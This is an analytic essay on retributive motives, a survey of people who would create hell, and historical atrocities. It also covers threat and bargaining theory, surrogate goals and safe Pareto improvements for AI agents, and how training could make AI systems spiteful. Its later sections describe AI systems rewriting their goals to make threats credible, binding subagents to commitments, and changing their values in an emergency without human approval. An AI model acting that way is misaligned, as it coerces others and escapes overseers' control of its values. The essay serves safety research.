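Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested whether people would spend their own money on retribution. In their game, two players could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. One of the two players, the punisher, then received another five francs and could spend them to take twice as much from the trustee. In the "hidden" rounds, the trustee was never told of the punishment and could not work it out from his final payment, so he could not learn a lesson from it.

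The 111 punishers, all men, spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones. They spent less when a computer, rather than the trustee, had set the return at zero. The same men punished in both cases, and the trustee ended up just as rich, so envy or general spite cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that a wish to harm can depend on blame. The men also punished on behalf of the other player, though less often than when they had been cheated themselves.

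Most participants did not describe themselves as vengeful. On average, they rated retributive motives 1.75 out of 5 and deterrence 3.06. Those who reported stronger retributive motives did not punish more in secret, so surveys might miss many people who act on such motives.

But the hidden rounds, like the money-burning games, measure a wish to make someone poorer rather than to make him feel bad. Punishers spent more when the trustee would find out, and Crockett and colleagues accept that this could reflect a wish either to teach him a lesson or to hurt his feelings.

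Other research suggests that the lesson matters a great deal to people who punish. Bauer and Poama describe experiments by Friederike Funk in which people who punished a wrongdoer felt that justice had been done only if the wrongdoer showed remorse. For people like this, suffering is largely a means of making the offender understand that they did wrong, and they might accept a painless way of doing so.

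### What keeps ordinary retribution within limits

Ordinary retributive views are much less dangerous than they might sound, because most people want severe punishment only for a small number of serious wrongdoers, and want it to end or at least to be in proportion to the crime.

To see how much these limits matter, suppose a world of 8 billion people punishes one person in a thousand for ten years each, a total of 80 million years of punishment. If it instead punishes one person in ten for a million years each, the total is 800 trillion years, which is ten million times as much. The larger number of victims accounts for a factor of 100, and the longer sentences for a factor of 100,000.

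Death has always limited how long a punishment can last. If digital minds are possible and can suffer, this limit could disappear. We would then have to rely on people's sense of proportion to limit punishment, and that sense may be weaker than it seems. In Moore's story, the guilty man cannot imagine any suffering so great that he would not deserve it, and Moore presents this as the reaction of a decent person.

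Hatred of a group can remove both limits. It adds targets by treating people as guilty for what they are. In a 1937 toast, Stalin promised to destroy anyone whose deeds or thoughts threatened the unity of the socialist state, along with their family. The wish to punish was still conditional in principle, but a child could meet the condition because of what their father had done or thought.

Hatred can also remove the reason to stop punishing someone. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* reports three studies in which people who saw an offender as less than human wanted harsher punishment and thought him less suitable for rehabilitation. Someone who punishes an enemy for being evil, and believes he can never become a better person, may see no reason ever to let him go. These results are mostly correlations, so some people may have decided on a harsh sentence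 first and then seen the offender as less than human to justify it.

### Religious and secular ideas of endless punishment

Neither limit applies in some traditional descriptions of hell. The Quran describes unbelievers whose skin God replaces whenever it burns through, so that they keep feeling the punishment. Two sayings in Sahih al-Bukhari, one of the most authoritative collections of Muhammad's sayings for Sunni Muslims, suggest that about a hundred or even a thousand people go to hell for every one who goes to paradise. In the *Summa Theologica* of the Christian theologian Thomas Aquinas, the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice.

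Aquinas goes on to explain that the blessed rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not directly in the punishment. This makes the passage less sadistic than it sounds, because a sadist would enjoy the suffering whether or not it was just.

Many believers reject eternal torment. Christian universalists think God will eventually save everyone, and annihilationists think the damned will cease to exist. Buddhist and Hindu traditions have a hell called Naraka, but beings stay there only until they work off their bad karma. Even people who believe in an eternal hell usually think judgment belongs to God, so most of them would probably consider it blasphemous for humans to build one. Some may also dread hell and wish it did not exist. The number of people who believe in hell is therefore a very poor estimate of how many would want to create it.

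People without any religion can also imagine hellish punishments. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy in which he paralyses Hitler, destroys his sight and hearing, and gives him an agonising cancer. Sapolsky firmly rejects acting on it. Judging people by their revenge fantasies can therefore be misleading, but a dictator with the same fantasy might not share Sapolsky's scruples.

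### How many people would create a hell?

Researchers who worry about the long-term effects of fanaticism tried to measure such wishes in a survey whose results they published in 2026. They questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them for the analysis. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

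- If hell did not exist or ceased to exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- If they could, they would "create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- "We should have a system in the world" that does this.

In a separate question, participants chose how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should have to feel "extreme, unbearable pain", with eleven possible answers from "Not at all" to "Forever". They also used a slider to show what proportion of all people they thought deserved unbearable pain forever.

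The researchers called a participant "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with at least one of the three statements (5 or more out of 7), chose "Forever", and put the proportion at 1% or more. The table shows, for each statement, the share of participants who met all three conditions.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
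| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| We should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

More than half the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7% does. Since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, these participants can't have been thinking only of Hitler and a few other tyrants.

Agreement with the statement about hell correlated only weakly with scores on a sadism questionnaire (0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Most of the variation in answers about hell therefore has little to do with how sadistic people are, as we would expect if many of them think of hell as a matter of justice. The researchers chose a questionnaire without any items about people deserving to suffer, so the correlation is not just a result of asking the same thing twice. Several measures of fanaticism,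 such as believing that some sources of knowledge are always correct, had slightly higher correlations with agreement, of 0.26 to 0.37.

### How far to trust the survey

The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the people they questioned. They dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people whose answers were contradictory, such as someone who said that 80% of humanity deserves a very happy life and 60% deserves eternal agony. A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

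Many participants who passed the filters still gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, where only 13% of respondents passed, 51% of those who did agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Some people may have agreed because they thought the threat of hell would make others behave. They would then have wanted the suffering as a means, or perhaps wanted only the threat.

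In an online discussion of the results, a reader noticed a table in which a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal agony. The researchers replied that this table included people who had failed the checks. In the filtered sample, the figure was 10%. The reader then argued that such a large drop suggests the Chinese participants were less careful than the British and American ones, so even the filtered Chinese data might contain more careless answers. He suggested using response times to estimate how many.

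The researcher who analysed the data answered that they had not recorded response times for individual questions, and that she did not accept the assumptions needed to model carelessness in other ways. She argued that people clicking at random would rarely meet the joint criterion, and said the proportion who met it hardly changed when she put the excluded participants back in.

Her first point is right. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement about hell about 43% of the time, because three of the seven answers count as agreement. They would choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and would almost always put the slider at 1% or more. All three would happen together about 4% of the time, so random clicking can't produce results of 11 to 25%.

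Her second point is less reassuring than it seems. If a third of a sample answers carefully and 12% of that third meet the criterion, while everyone else clicks at random, the figure for the whole sample should be only about 7%. The real figures for the whole sample were hardly lower than those for the careful respondents, so many of the excluded participants cannot have been clicking at random. They may have meant what they said, or they may have had a habit of agreeing with statements and choosing the last option, which could easily lead them to meet the criterion. If some people with this habit passed the attention checks, they would inflate the results, perhaps more in some countries than in others. The survey is therefore poor evidence that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans.

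The participants were also paid volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the general population. On one panel, 39% of the Americans were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another, a figure much closer to those from representative surveys. People who want to finish quickly may use a question about evil people just to express disapproval of them. Hardly anyone has thought seriously about what a million years of agony would be like. Participants could also agree without paying anything, whereas the punishers in Crockett and colleagues' game had to pay to punish.

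The researchers reply that giving orders to a sufficiently powerful AI system might one day be as easy as answering a survey, so even a thoughtless preference could have terrible consequences. This is a reason to take casual answers more seriously than usual, but we still don't know how many people would give the same answer if they knew the suffering would really happen. The survey makes it hard to believe that nobody wants endless suffering for the wicked, though the true share who do could be well below 10%.

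### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

People may not mean what they say in surveys, so what they have done when they had the power to hurt millions is also important evidence. The same researchers listed the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and judged fanaticism a major driver of eight. By fanaticism they mean absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They attribute the other two cases mainly to greed (Leopold II's Congo) and competition between great powers (the First World War).

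The ten cases account for about 181 million deaths, or 68% of the deaths from the 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The count of eight out of ten depends on some debatable choices, and the researchers point out that they are not historians. They count the Second World War as three separate events. They exclude the Atlantic slave trade because most of its victims died before 1800, and famines they consider unintended, including those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people. One critic objected that the Mongol conquests were about empire and needed no ideology. Still, Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for so many deaths that fanaticism would be prominent on almost any such list.

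The researchers focus on intentional deaths because they think these reveal what people want for its own sake. This is doubtful, because people also kill intentionally as a means to something else, as when an army kills everyone in a town to take its land. Killing also differs from causing suffering, since a murderer may be content with a painless death. And death counts can understate suffering. North Korea's government has killed far fewer people in recent decades than any regime on the list, but most of the country's 26 million people live in misery.

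The list is therefore compatible with MacAskill's view that people have typically committed atrocities as a means to something else or as a side effect. A fanatic who kills a million people to bring about a perfect society regards the killing as necessary to achieve it. To find out whether anyone wanted the victims to suffer, we have to look at how the perpetrators treated them.

### The Holocaust

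The Nazis' central aim was to get rid of the Jews, and from 1941 this meant killing them. The plan would have succeeded just as well if every victim had died in their sleep, so by the test of failure the agony of the gas chambers was a side effect. The SS, which ran the extermination camps, turned to gas partly because mass shootings distressed the shooters, but it showed no comparable concern for the victims.

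An SS court distinguished killing from cruelty in the case of Max Täubner, an SS officer who organised his own massacres of Jews in Ukraine. In 1943 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The judges said that the deaths of the Jews were no loss, but they objected to his cruelty, his indiscipline and the photographs he had taken. The SS tolerated or encouraged cruelty on a vast scale elsewhere, so the verdict is better evidence of its official policy than of what its members wanted.

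Historians disagree about why ordinary Germans took part in the Holocaust. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen. Before their first massacre, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at first. Browning explains the others' participation largely by conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to look weak. He also describes a smaller group who became enthusiastic killers. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen argues that the perpetrators killed because they believed the Jews deserved it. He points to the beatings and humiliations they inflicted without orders, some at the very end of the war, when they had nothing left to gain.

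Even such cruelty, which seems to be the best evidence that perpetrators wanted suffering as an end, is ambiguous. The journalist Gitta Sereny asked Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka extermination camp, why the guards had humiliated people they were about to kill anyway. He replied that it conditioned the men who had to carry out the killings and made it possible for them to kill. If this is true, cruelty that seemed pointless was a means of overcoming the guards' inhibitions. But Stangl had a strong motive to make the camp sound more rational than it was, and many guards may have enjoyed what they did even if his explanation is true.

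Retribution was also part of Nazi ideology. In January 1939, Hitler threatened that if "international Jewish financiers" caused another world war, the Jews in Europe would be annihilated, and he repeatedly referred to this "prophecy" during the killing. He presented the genocide as punishment for something the victims had not done. Anyone who believed him could want Jews to suffer and think it was justice. This makes the motive conditional, but the condition was a delusion, and no Jew could have disproved it by behaving well.

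### Stalin's Great Purge

In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police executed about 680,000 people. An order of July 1937 gave each region quotas for how many people to shoot and how many to send to labour camps, and regional officials often asked for higher quotas. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to remove anyone who might help the enemy from within. On this view, the killing was a means to that end, and the suffering of those shot was not part of the plan.

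The shootings worked mainly by removing people rather than by frightening others, because the police carried out most of them in secret and told many of the victims' relatives that the victim was serving ten years "without the right of correspondence". The arrests and show trials did frighten people, so terror may still have been a purpose of the purge as a whole.

The torture was clearly a means of getting confessions. Interrogators beat prisoners until they confessed to imaginary plots and named accomplices. The confessions were worthless as information, but they justified the last round of arrests and supplied names for the next one. An interrogator with a quota to fill needed nothing more once the prisoner signed.

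There are signs that Stalin himself enjoyed revenge. He reportedly told colleagues that nothing was sweeter than to choose an enemy, prepare the blow, take revenge and go to bed. The story comes from his political rivals, so it may not be true. Even if it is, it is evidence only of his feelings towards a few men he hated. He did not know most of the people who died under the quotas, and he could have enjoyed ruining a rival while being indifferent to the thousands of others whose death warrants he signed.

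### Leopold's Congo

The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, fits MacAskill's description best. As Adam Hochschild recounts in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Leopold's agents wanted wild rubber, which was painful and exhausting to collect. They took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, and flogged men who fell short. Soldiers had to account for their bullets by bringing back a severed hand for each one, and some cut hands off living people to make up the number. Hochschild accepts an estimate that the population fell by about 10 million, though nobody took a reliable census and other historians think the figure was lower. Disease, hunger and a falling birth rate accounted for much of the loss.

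The hostages' fear was a means, because the system worked by making men desperate to get their wives back. The famine that followed when nobody was free to grow food was a side effect, and it hurt Leopold's profits by killing the people who collected his rubber. Some of the cruelty seems to have served no commercial purpose. A visitor reported that Léon Rom, an officer at Stanley Falls, had decorated a flower bed with the heads of 21 people. Using them as decoration suggests that Rom was not interested only in rubber, though he may also have hoped to frighten the survivors into obedience.

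After Belgium took over the colony in 1908, reports of the worst abuses declined. Hochschild attributes this partly to reform, but also to the spread of rubber plantations and a new tax that forced Africans to work for wages. This was roughly a real test of substitution. The colonial authorities found another way to get labour and gave up much of the hostage-taking and mutilation, which suggests that most of that suffering had been a means to an end. The new system was still coercive and caused a great deal of suffering.

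## Suffering as a means in threats and conflict

Leopold's agents held women hostage because their husbands wanted them back, and the scheme would have worked just as well if the agents had no feelings about the women. Whenever anyone cares about suffering, whether their own or someone else's, others have a possible reason to threaten it. Suppose one civilisation cares about the welfare of digital minds and its rival does not. The rival could threaten to create billions of miserable minds unless it gets more territory. If it carried out the threat, those minds would suffer only because the first civilisation cared about them.

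### How a threat works

A threat has four steps: a demand, a commitment, a response and, if the target refuses, the threatened harm. A kidnapper demands a ransom. He commits himself to hurting the hostage if he isn't paid, or tries to persuade the family that he is committed. The family pays or refuses. If they refuse, he hurts the hostage or backs down.

Once the family has refused to pay, a kidnapper who only wants money has no reason to hurt the hostage. Doing so won't get him the ransom, and it will make the police look harder for him. A family that realises this won't believe his threat, so he needs a way to make sure he will carry it out even though he won't want to. A shopkeeper who warns that she will call the police on thieves doesn't have this problem, because she would want to call them anyway.

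The kidnapper can commit himself by making it harder to back down. If he plans more kidnappings, he has a reputation to protect, since families will stop paying once they hear that he releases hostages without a ransom. Or he can leave the hostage with an accomplice who has orders to act at a set time and can't receive new ones. This gives him less control but gives the family more reason to pay. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect.

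If victims always believed committed threats and gave in, nobody would have to carry one out. Suffering results when the commitment is real and the victim refuses anyway, perhaps because they think the threatener is bluffing or have themselves committed to refusing.

An agent might also commit itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI system could have a reason to alter its own goals so that it can threaten, promise or resist blackmail more effectively. This works only if others can observe at least part of those goals. A threat is more credible when the agent making it is known to want to carry it out, so an agent that began with no interest in suffering could make itself want suffering as an end, at least for those who defied it. The argument is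 theoretical, but human anger may have evolved for much the same reason.

### A worked example

Suppose a concession is worth 10 units to the threatener. Carrying out a failed threat costs the threatener 1 unit and the victim 100. The threatener has committed itself, so it carries out every threat that fails. If a threat succeeds with probability *q*, the threatener's average gain is

10*q* − (1 − *q*)

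This is positive when 11*q* > 1, so the threat is worth making if *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The victim suffers in the remaining 1 − *q* of cases.

| Chance that the threat succeeds | Threatener's average gain | Share of threats carried out | Average harm if it makes the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | 95% | 95 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% | 90 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 10% | 10 |

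The victim's loss of 100 matters to the threatener only because a more frightening threat may be more likely to succeed. An indifferent threatener therefore has no reason to keep the harm small, and may have a reason to make it as large as possible with the same resources.

More generally, if the concession is worth *G* and carrying out the threat costs *c*, the threat is profitable when *q* is greater than *c*/(*G* + *c*). If better technology reduced the cost in the example from 1 to 0.01, the threshold would fall from 9% to about 0.1%. Threatening victims who gave in only once in 500 times would then be profitable, even if the threatener had to carry out the other 499 threats.

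The harm is greatest when *q* is just above the threshold, because victims then give in often enough to make threats profitable but usually refuse. If victims gave in 10% of the time instead of half the time, the average harm per threat would rise from 50 to 90. If they gave in only 5% of the time, a threatener who knew this would stop making threats. More courage can therefore make things worse if it is not enough to deter threats, although giving in can also do harm, such as by encouraging the threatener to come back.

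### Victims who never give in

A threatener who knows that a particular victim will never concede expects to lose 1 unit by threatening that victim, so one who cares only about concessions will look for another victim. But the victim has to make its refusal known before the threatener commits. If each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the threatener carries out the threat even though both would rather have avoided it.

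The threatener must also be able to tell resolute victims from the rest. Suppose 80% of victims never concede, 20% always do, and they all look alike. A threat then succeeds 20% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2, so the threatener threatens everyone, and the resolute victims suffer because they don't concede.

Refusing a threat is also harder than announcing that one will refuse. Once a committed threatener has made a threat, a victim who would lose 10 by conceding and 100 by refusing has a strong incentive to give in, just as the kidnapper has a strong incentive to back down after a refusal. A threatener with many potential victims may also carry out its threat against one who refuses in order to influence the others. It loses 1 unit by doing so, and gains 10 if this persuades even one other victim to concede.

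### Why rational parties fail to agree

When a threatener carries out a threat, both sides usually end up worse off than they could have been. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks a similar question about war, which is why rational states don't agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. In its example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

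In general, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

As long as fighting brings some losses, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake, there is always some division that both prefer to war. Fearon therefore thinks an explanation of war must show what stops a state from finding a better deal, as well as why it might expect to gain from fighting.

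One obstacle to a deal is private information. If each state is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Two rational states with the same information should agree about the odds, so Fearon traces the disagreement to things only one side knows, such as its tactics or how long its people would put up with a war. Neither state can take the other's word about these things, because a weak state can get a better deal by pretending to be strong. Threats raise the same problem, since kidnappers want to seem committed and families want to seem unable to pay.

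Even states that know everything about each other may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but next year B will have a 90% chance of winning a war. A can expect to gain $30 by fighting now. Next year it would lose $10 on average by fighting, so B could offer it almost nothing. B would like to avoid a war today by promising A a fair share next year, but once B is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. A may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon argues that B's growing power would not cause a war between rational states if B could bind itself to its promise.

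Finally, the stakes may be hard to divide, as when two princes want the same throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the sides can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Taking turns was presumably not considered in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war after a dispute about who should be king of Spain, but Fearon attributes that to political convention rather than to thrones being impossible to share. Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so many disputes about indivisible things are partly problems of trust.

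### Would advanced AI systems do better?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider when research could prevent conflict between AGIs, AI systems with general intelligence. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives two reasons why even very capable AGIs might engage in conflict. They might fail to avoid conflicts that are costly for them, or a conflict that we consider terrible might not be costly for them.

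AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, which would help with problems caused by private information and distrust. But the ability to make firm commitments could also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in demands that total 120% of the resource before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible. But a rival that knew this could demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

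Those who start a conflict may also lose little from it because others do the suffering. Fearon mentions that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens are harmed by it. He leaves this out of his theory but considers it very important in practice. It could matter even more for s-risks. If two AI systems fought by creating miserable digital minds, the minds would have no say in the negotiations, and the systems would count only the computing power they had used as a loss. Even a perfectly rational agreement between the systems might therefore do nothing for the victims.

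### Why fanatics are hard to bargain with

People tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. He may care so much about winning that he would carry out a threat even if doing so harms him, but he may also feel no duty to be honest with people he considers evil. In September 1938 Britain and France believed Hitler's threat of war and let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He had said it was his last territorial demand in Europe, but six months later he occupied Prague. After that, Britain and France had little reason to trust any agreement with him.

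Threats are more dangerous when they come from a fanatic, because every threat includes a promise not to do the harm if the victim complies. A kidnapper says that he will hurt the hostage if the family refuses, but also that he won't if they pay. A family that believes only the first part has little reason to pay. A fanatic's victims may believe that he will hurt them if they refuse, and still refuse because they expect him to hurt them anyway or to come back for more.

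The pattern is plausible, but it has exceptions. A fanatic may keep an agreement that suits him, as Stalin largely kept his 1939 pact with Hitler until Hitler broke it. Ordinary politicians may also break their word. It matters most whether the other side can check that the agreement still suits both of them.

### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

If threats are hard to prevent, it may be easier to make them less harmful. Baumann proposed doing this by giving AI agents *surrogate goals*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob can prepare for this by making his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about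 her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

In the worked example, a surrogate goal does not change the value of the concession (10), the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat (1) or the chance of success (*q*). The threatener's average gain is therefore still 10*q* − (1 − *q*), while the victim's loss from a failed threat falls from 100 to zero. The threatener is no worse off without the harm because it never gained anything from it.

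So far, Alice has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. Bob can give her a reason to target the surrogate goal by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests. Unlike a policy of never conceding, a surrogate goal doesn't leave Alice worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is, as he would if he offered Alice money to leave him alone.

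Surrogate goals can't prevent suffering that an agent wants for its own sake, because neither a sadist nor an avenger would accept burning money as a substitute.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy in 101 invented scenarios. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model passed if it gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Training the model on examples worked much better than telling it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. The translation method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

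The experiment shows that a developer can get roughly the right responses in simple cases, even from models that are now old, but not that a real threatener would believe the model and switch to the harmless threat. The researchers also had to write their prompts carefully, because some models tended never to give in and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones.

### Making conflict less destructive for everyone

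A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this is certain no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default they would back their demands with armies, and if both demanded the desert, a devastating war would follow.

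The countries could instead tell their representatives to use no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were war. The representatives would then face the same strategic choice as before. If they would have fought before, they should now both make unarmed demands, which does no harm. If one would have yielded, that one should still yield. The countries have to assume only that the representatives ignore options that are always worse than another and treat situations with the same structure the same way. They don't have to predict what the representatives will do. Each country also makes its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could secretly send an army.

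Two sides may fail to agree on a fair outcome when each expects to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who holds firm while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, but if both expect to win, both will turn it down.

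Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the players choose on paper, after committing to act on the result in a particular way. In this version, one player has an extra option that produces a larger total for the pair, and the players can pay each other, so they can improve every outcome while keeping the structure of the game.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
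| Both hold firm | −9 each | −2 each |
| One holds firm | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players should choose as they would have before. Even a player who is sure of winning has no reason to object. But the new payoff of −2 comes from a lottery in which the players still crash 5 times in 12, so the agreement makes conflict less frequent but doesn't rule it out. In tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made such improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

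Another approach keeps the original demands and changes only what happens when they clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). For example, two AI systems could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. That would be a poor solution if the simulation had to be so detailed that its soldiers could suffer.

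Single combat between champions is an old version of the same idea, and shows how it can fail. In the Bible, Goliath promises that the Philistines will become Israel's servants if he loses, but they run away when David kills him.

### Why agents might refuse

A plan that would leave everyone better off may still fail if one side doesn't want to take part. The main difficulty is that making conflict less harmful can make hard bargaining more tempting. Once Bob knows that a failed threat will only cost Alice $100, he may want to tell his agent never to give in. If Alice suspects this, she will go back to threatening his business. Oesterheld and colleagues worried about a similar problem in their models, which might resist a surrogate threat because it would do the user no real harm.

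Bob therefore has to convince Alice that his agent would concede as often as it would if his business were at stake. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses ways to make this precise. One is to require each side to make the same demands as it would if the other had refused to take part. Existing results show that agents can each prefer to join under conditions like these, but these results depend on each agent being able to check how the other *would* have behaved in situations that never arise. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

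A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already knows it has nothing to lose can set its demands too high. Developers might also block the method by accident. For example, requiring human approval for any change to an AI system's values is sensible in most circumstances, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on.

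A low chance that a powerful agent values suffering is therefore not very reassuring. The threatener in the worked example places no value on suffering, yet it threatens anyone who is likely enough to give in. To judge whether a real agent would do the same, it is more useful to ask what others have that it wants, how much they care about suffering, whether it can commit itself to a threat, and how easily it could carry one out.

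## Whether AI systems could come to want suffering

An AI system that wanted suffering for its own sake would have no reason to stop causing it, whereas an agent that makes threats only to win concessions can stop once it has them. Few developers would build such a system on purpose, but writers on s-risks suggest three ways it could happen by accident. Competition during training could reward a wish to harm rivals, a model could pick up cruelty from human writing, or a mistake could reverse or distort a goal that the designers meant to be kind. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained to answer questions or carry out tasks.

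### How competition could reward spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes several ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful. In one, a developer has two agents play a game and keeps whichever scores higher. An agent with 50 points can beat a rival with 60 by gaining 11 points or by destroying 11 of the rival's. If destroying points is easier, the developer will end up keeping agents that do so. This wouldn't happen if the developer judged each agent by its own score alone. As with spite in nature, harming a rival also helps less when there are many rivals.

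In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an agent that wants to win makes the same moves as an agent that wants its opponent to lose. Both receive the same reward, so training can't favor the first. They would behave differently only later, in a situation where an agent could leave the other player alone without giving anything up.

Spite can also benefit an agent when each agent keeps only what it earns, because spite works as a commitment. Economists have studied this with models in which agents act rationally on their own preferences, while selection depends on the resulting material payoffs. Macé and colleagues cite two such models, by Alex Possajennikov (2000) and by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007), as showing that selection can favour spite in games of "strategic substitution". In these games, the more one player does, the less the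 other gains from doing more.

A simple example of my own shows how this works. Two firms sell fish in the same market, fishing costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total catch. A firm that catches *x* while its rival catches *y* earns

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*)

If both firms care only about profit, each catches 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that one firm is spiteful and tries to maximise its own profit minus a third of its rival's. It catches more than a selfish firm would, because a larger catch lowers the price and so hurts the rival. A rival that knows this catches less, which leaves more of the market to the spiteful firm.

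| Pair | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 16 | 16 |
| First spiteful, second selfish | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| Both spiteful | 13.5 | 13.5 |

A firm earns more by being spiteful whatever its rival is like, so selection favours spite even though two spiteful firms earn less than two selfish ones. Selection stops increasing spite once the rivals put a weight of one third on each other's losses, because a firm with a higher or lower weight then earns less than they do.

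The result depends on the rival knowing about the spite. If the rival catches its usual 4, the spiteful firm catches about 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than it would have earned by being selfish. Macé and colleagues mention a more general result, that selection doesn't favour preferences about other agents if those agents can't observe them. AI systems may find it easier than firms to observe each other's preferences, since they might be able to inspect each other's code.

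Training could also produce an agent that punishes too harshly. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each would punish any cheat forever. Nobody cheats, so nobody has to punish, and training never penalises the agents for their severity. Macé and colleagues add that wanting to punish wrongdoers may be simpler to learn than working out when punishment is useful. An agent might then come to value retribution for its own sake, and show it only after training, when somebody breaks a rule.

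The spiteful firm wants its rival to lose money and doesn't care whether anyone suffers as a result. A preference learned in such a setting would become an agential s-risk only if it extended to beings that can suffer, and to situations where harming them brings no reward.

### What competitive training has done so far

Early language models had little chance to learn spite in this way, because they were trained mainly to predict text and to produce answers that human raters liked. Developers now have reasons to add competition to training. For example, *SPIRAL* describes a method for improving models' reasoning by having them play zero-sum games against ever better versions of themselves.

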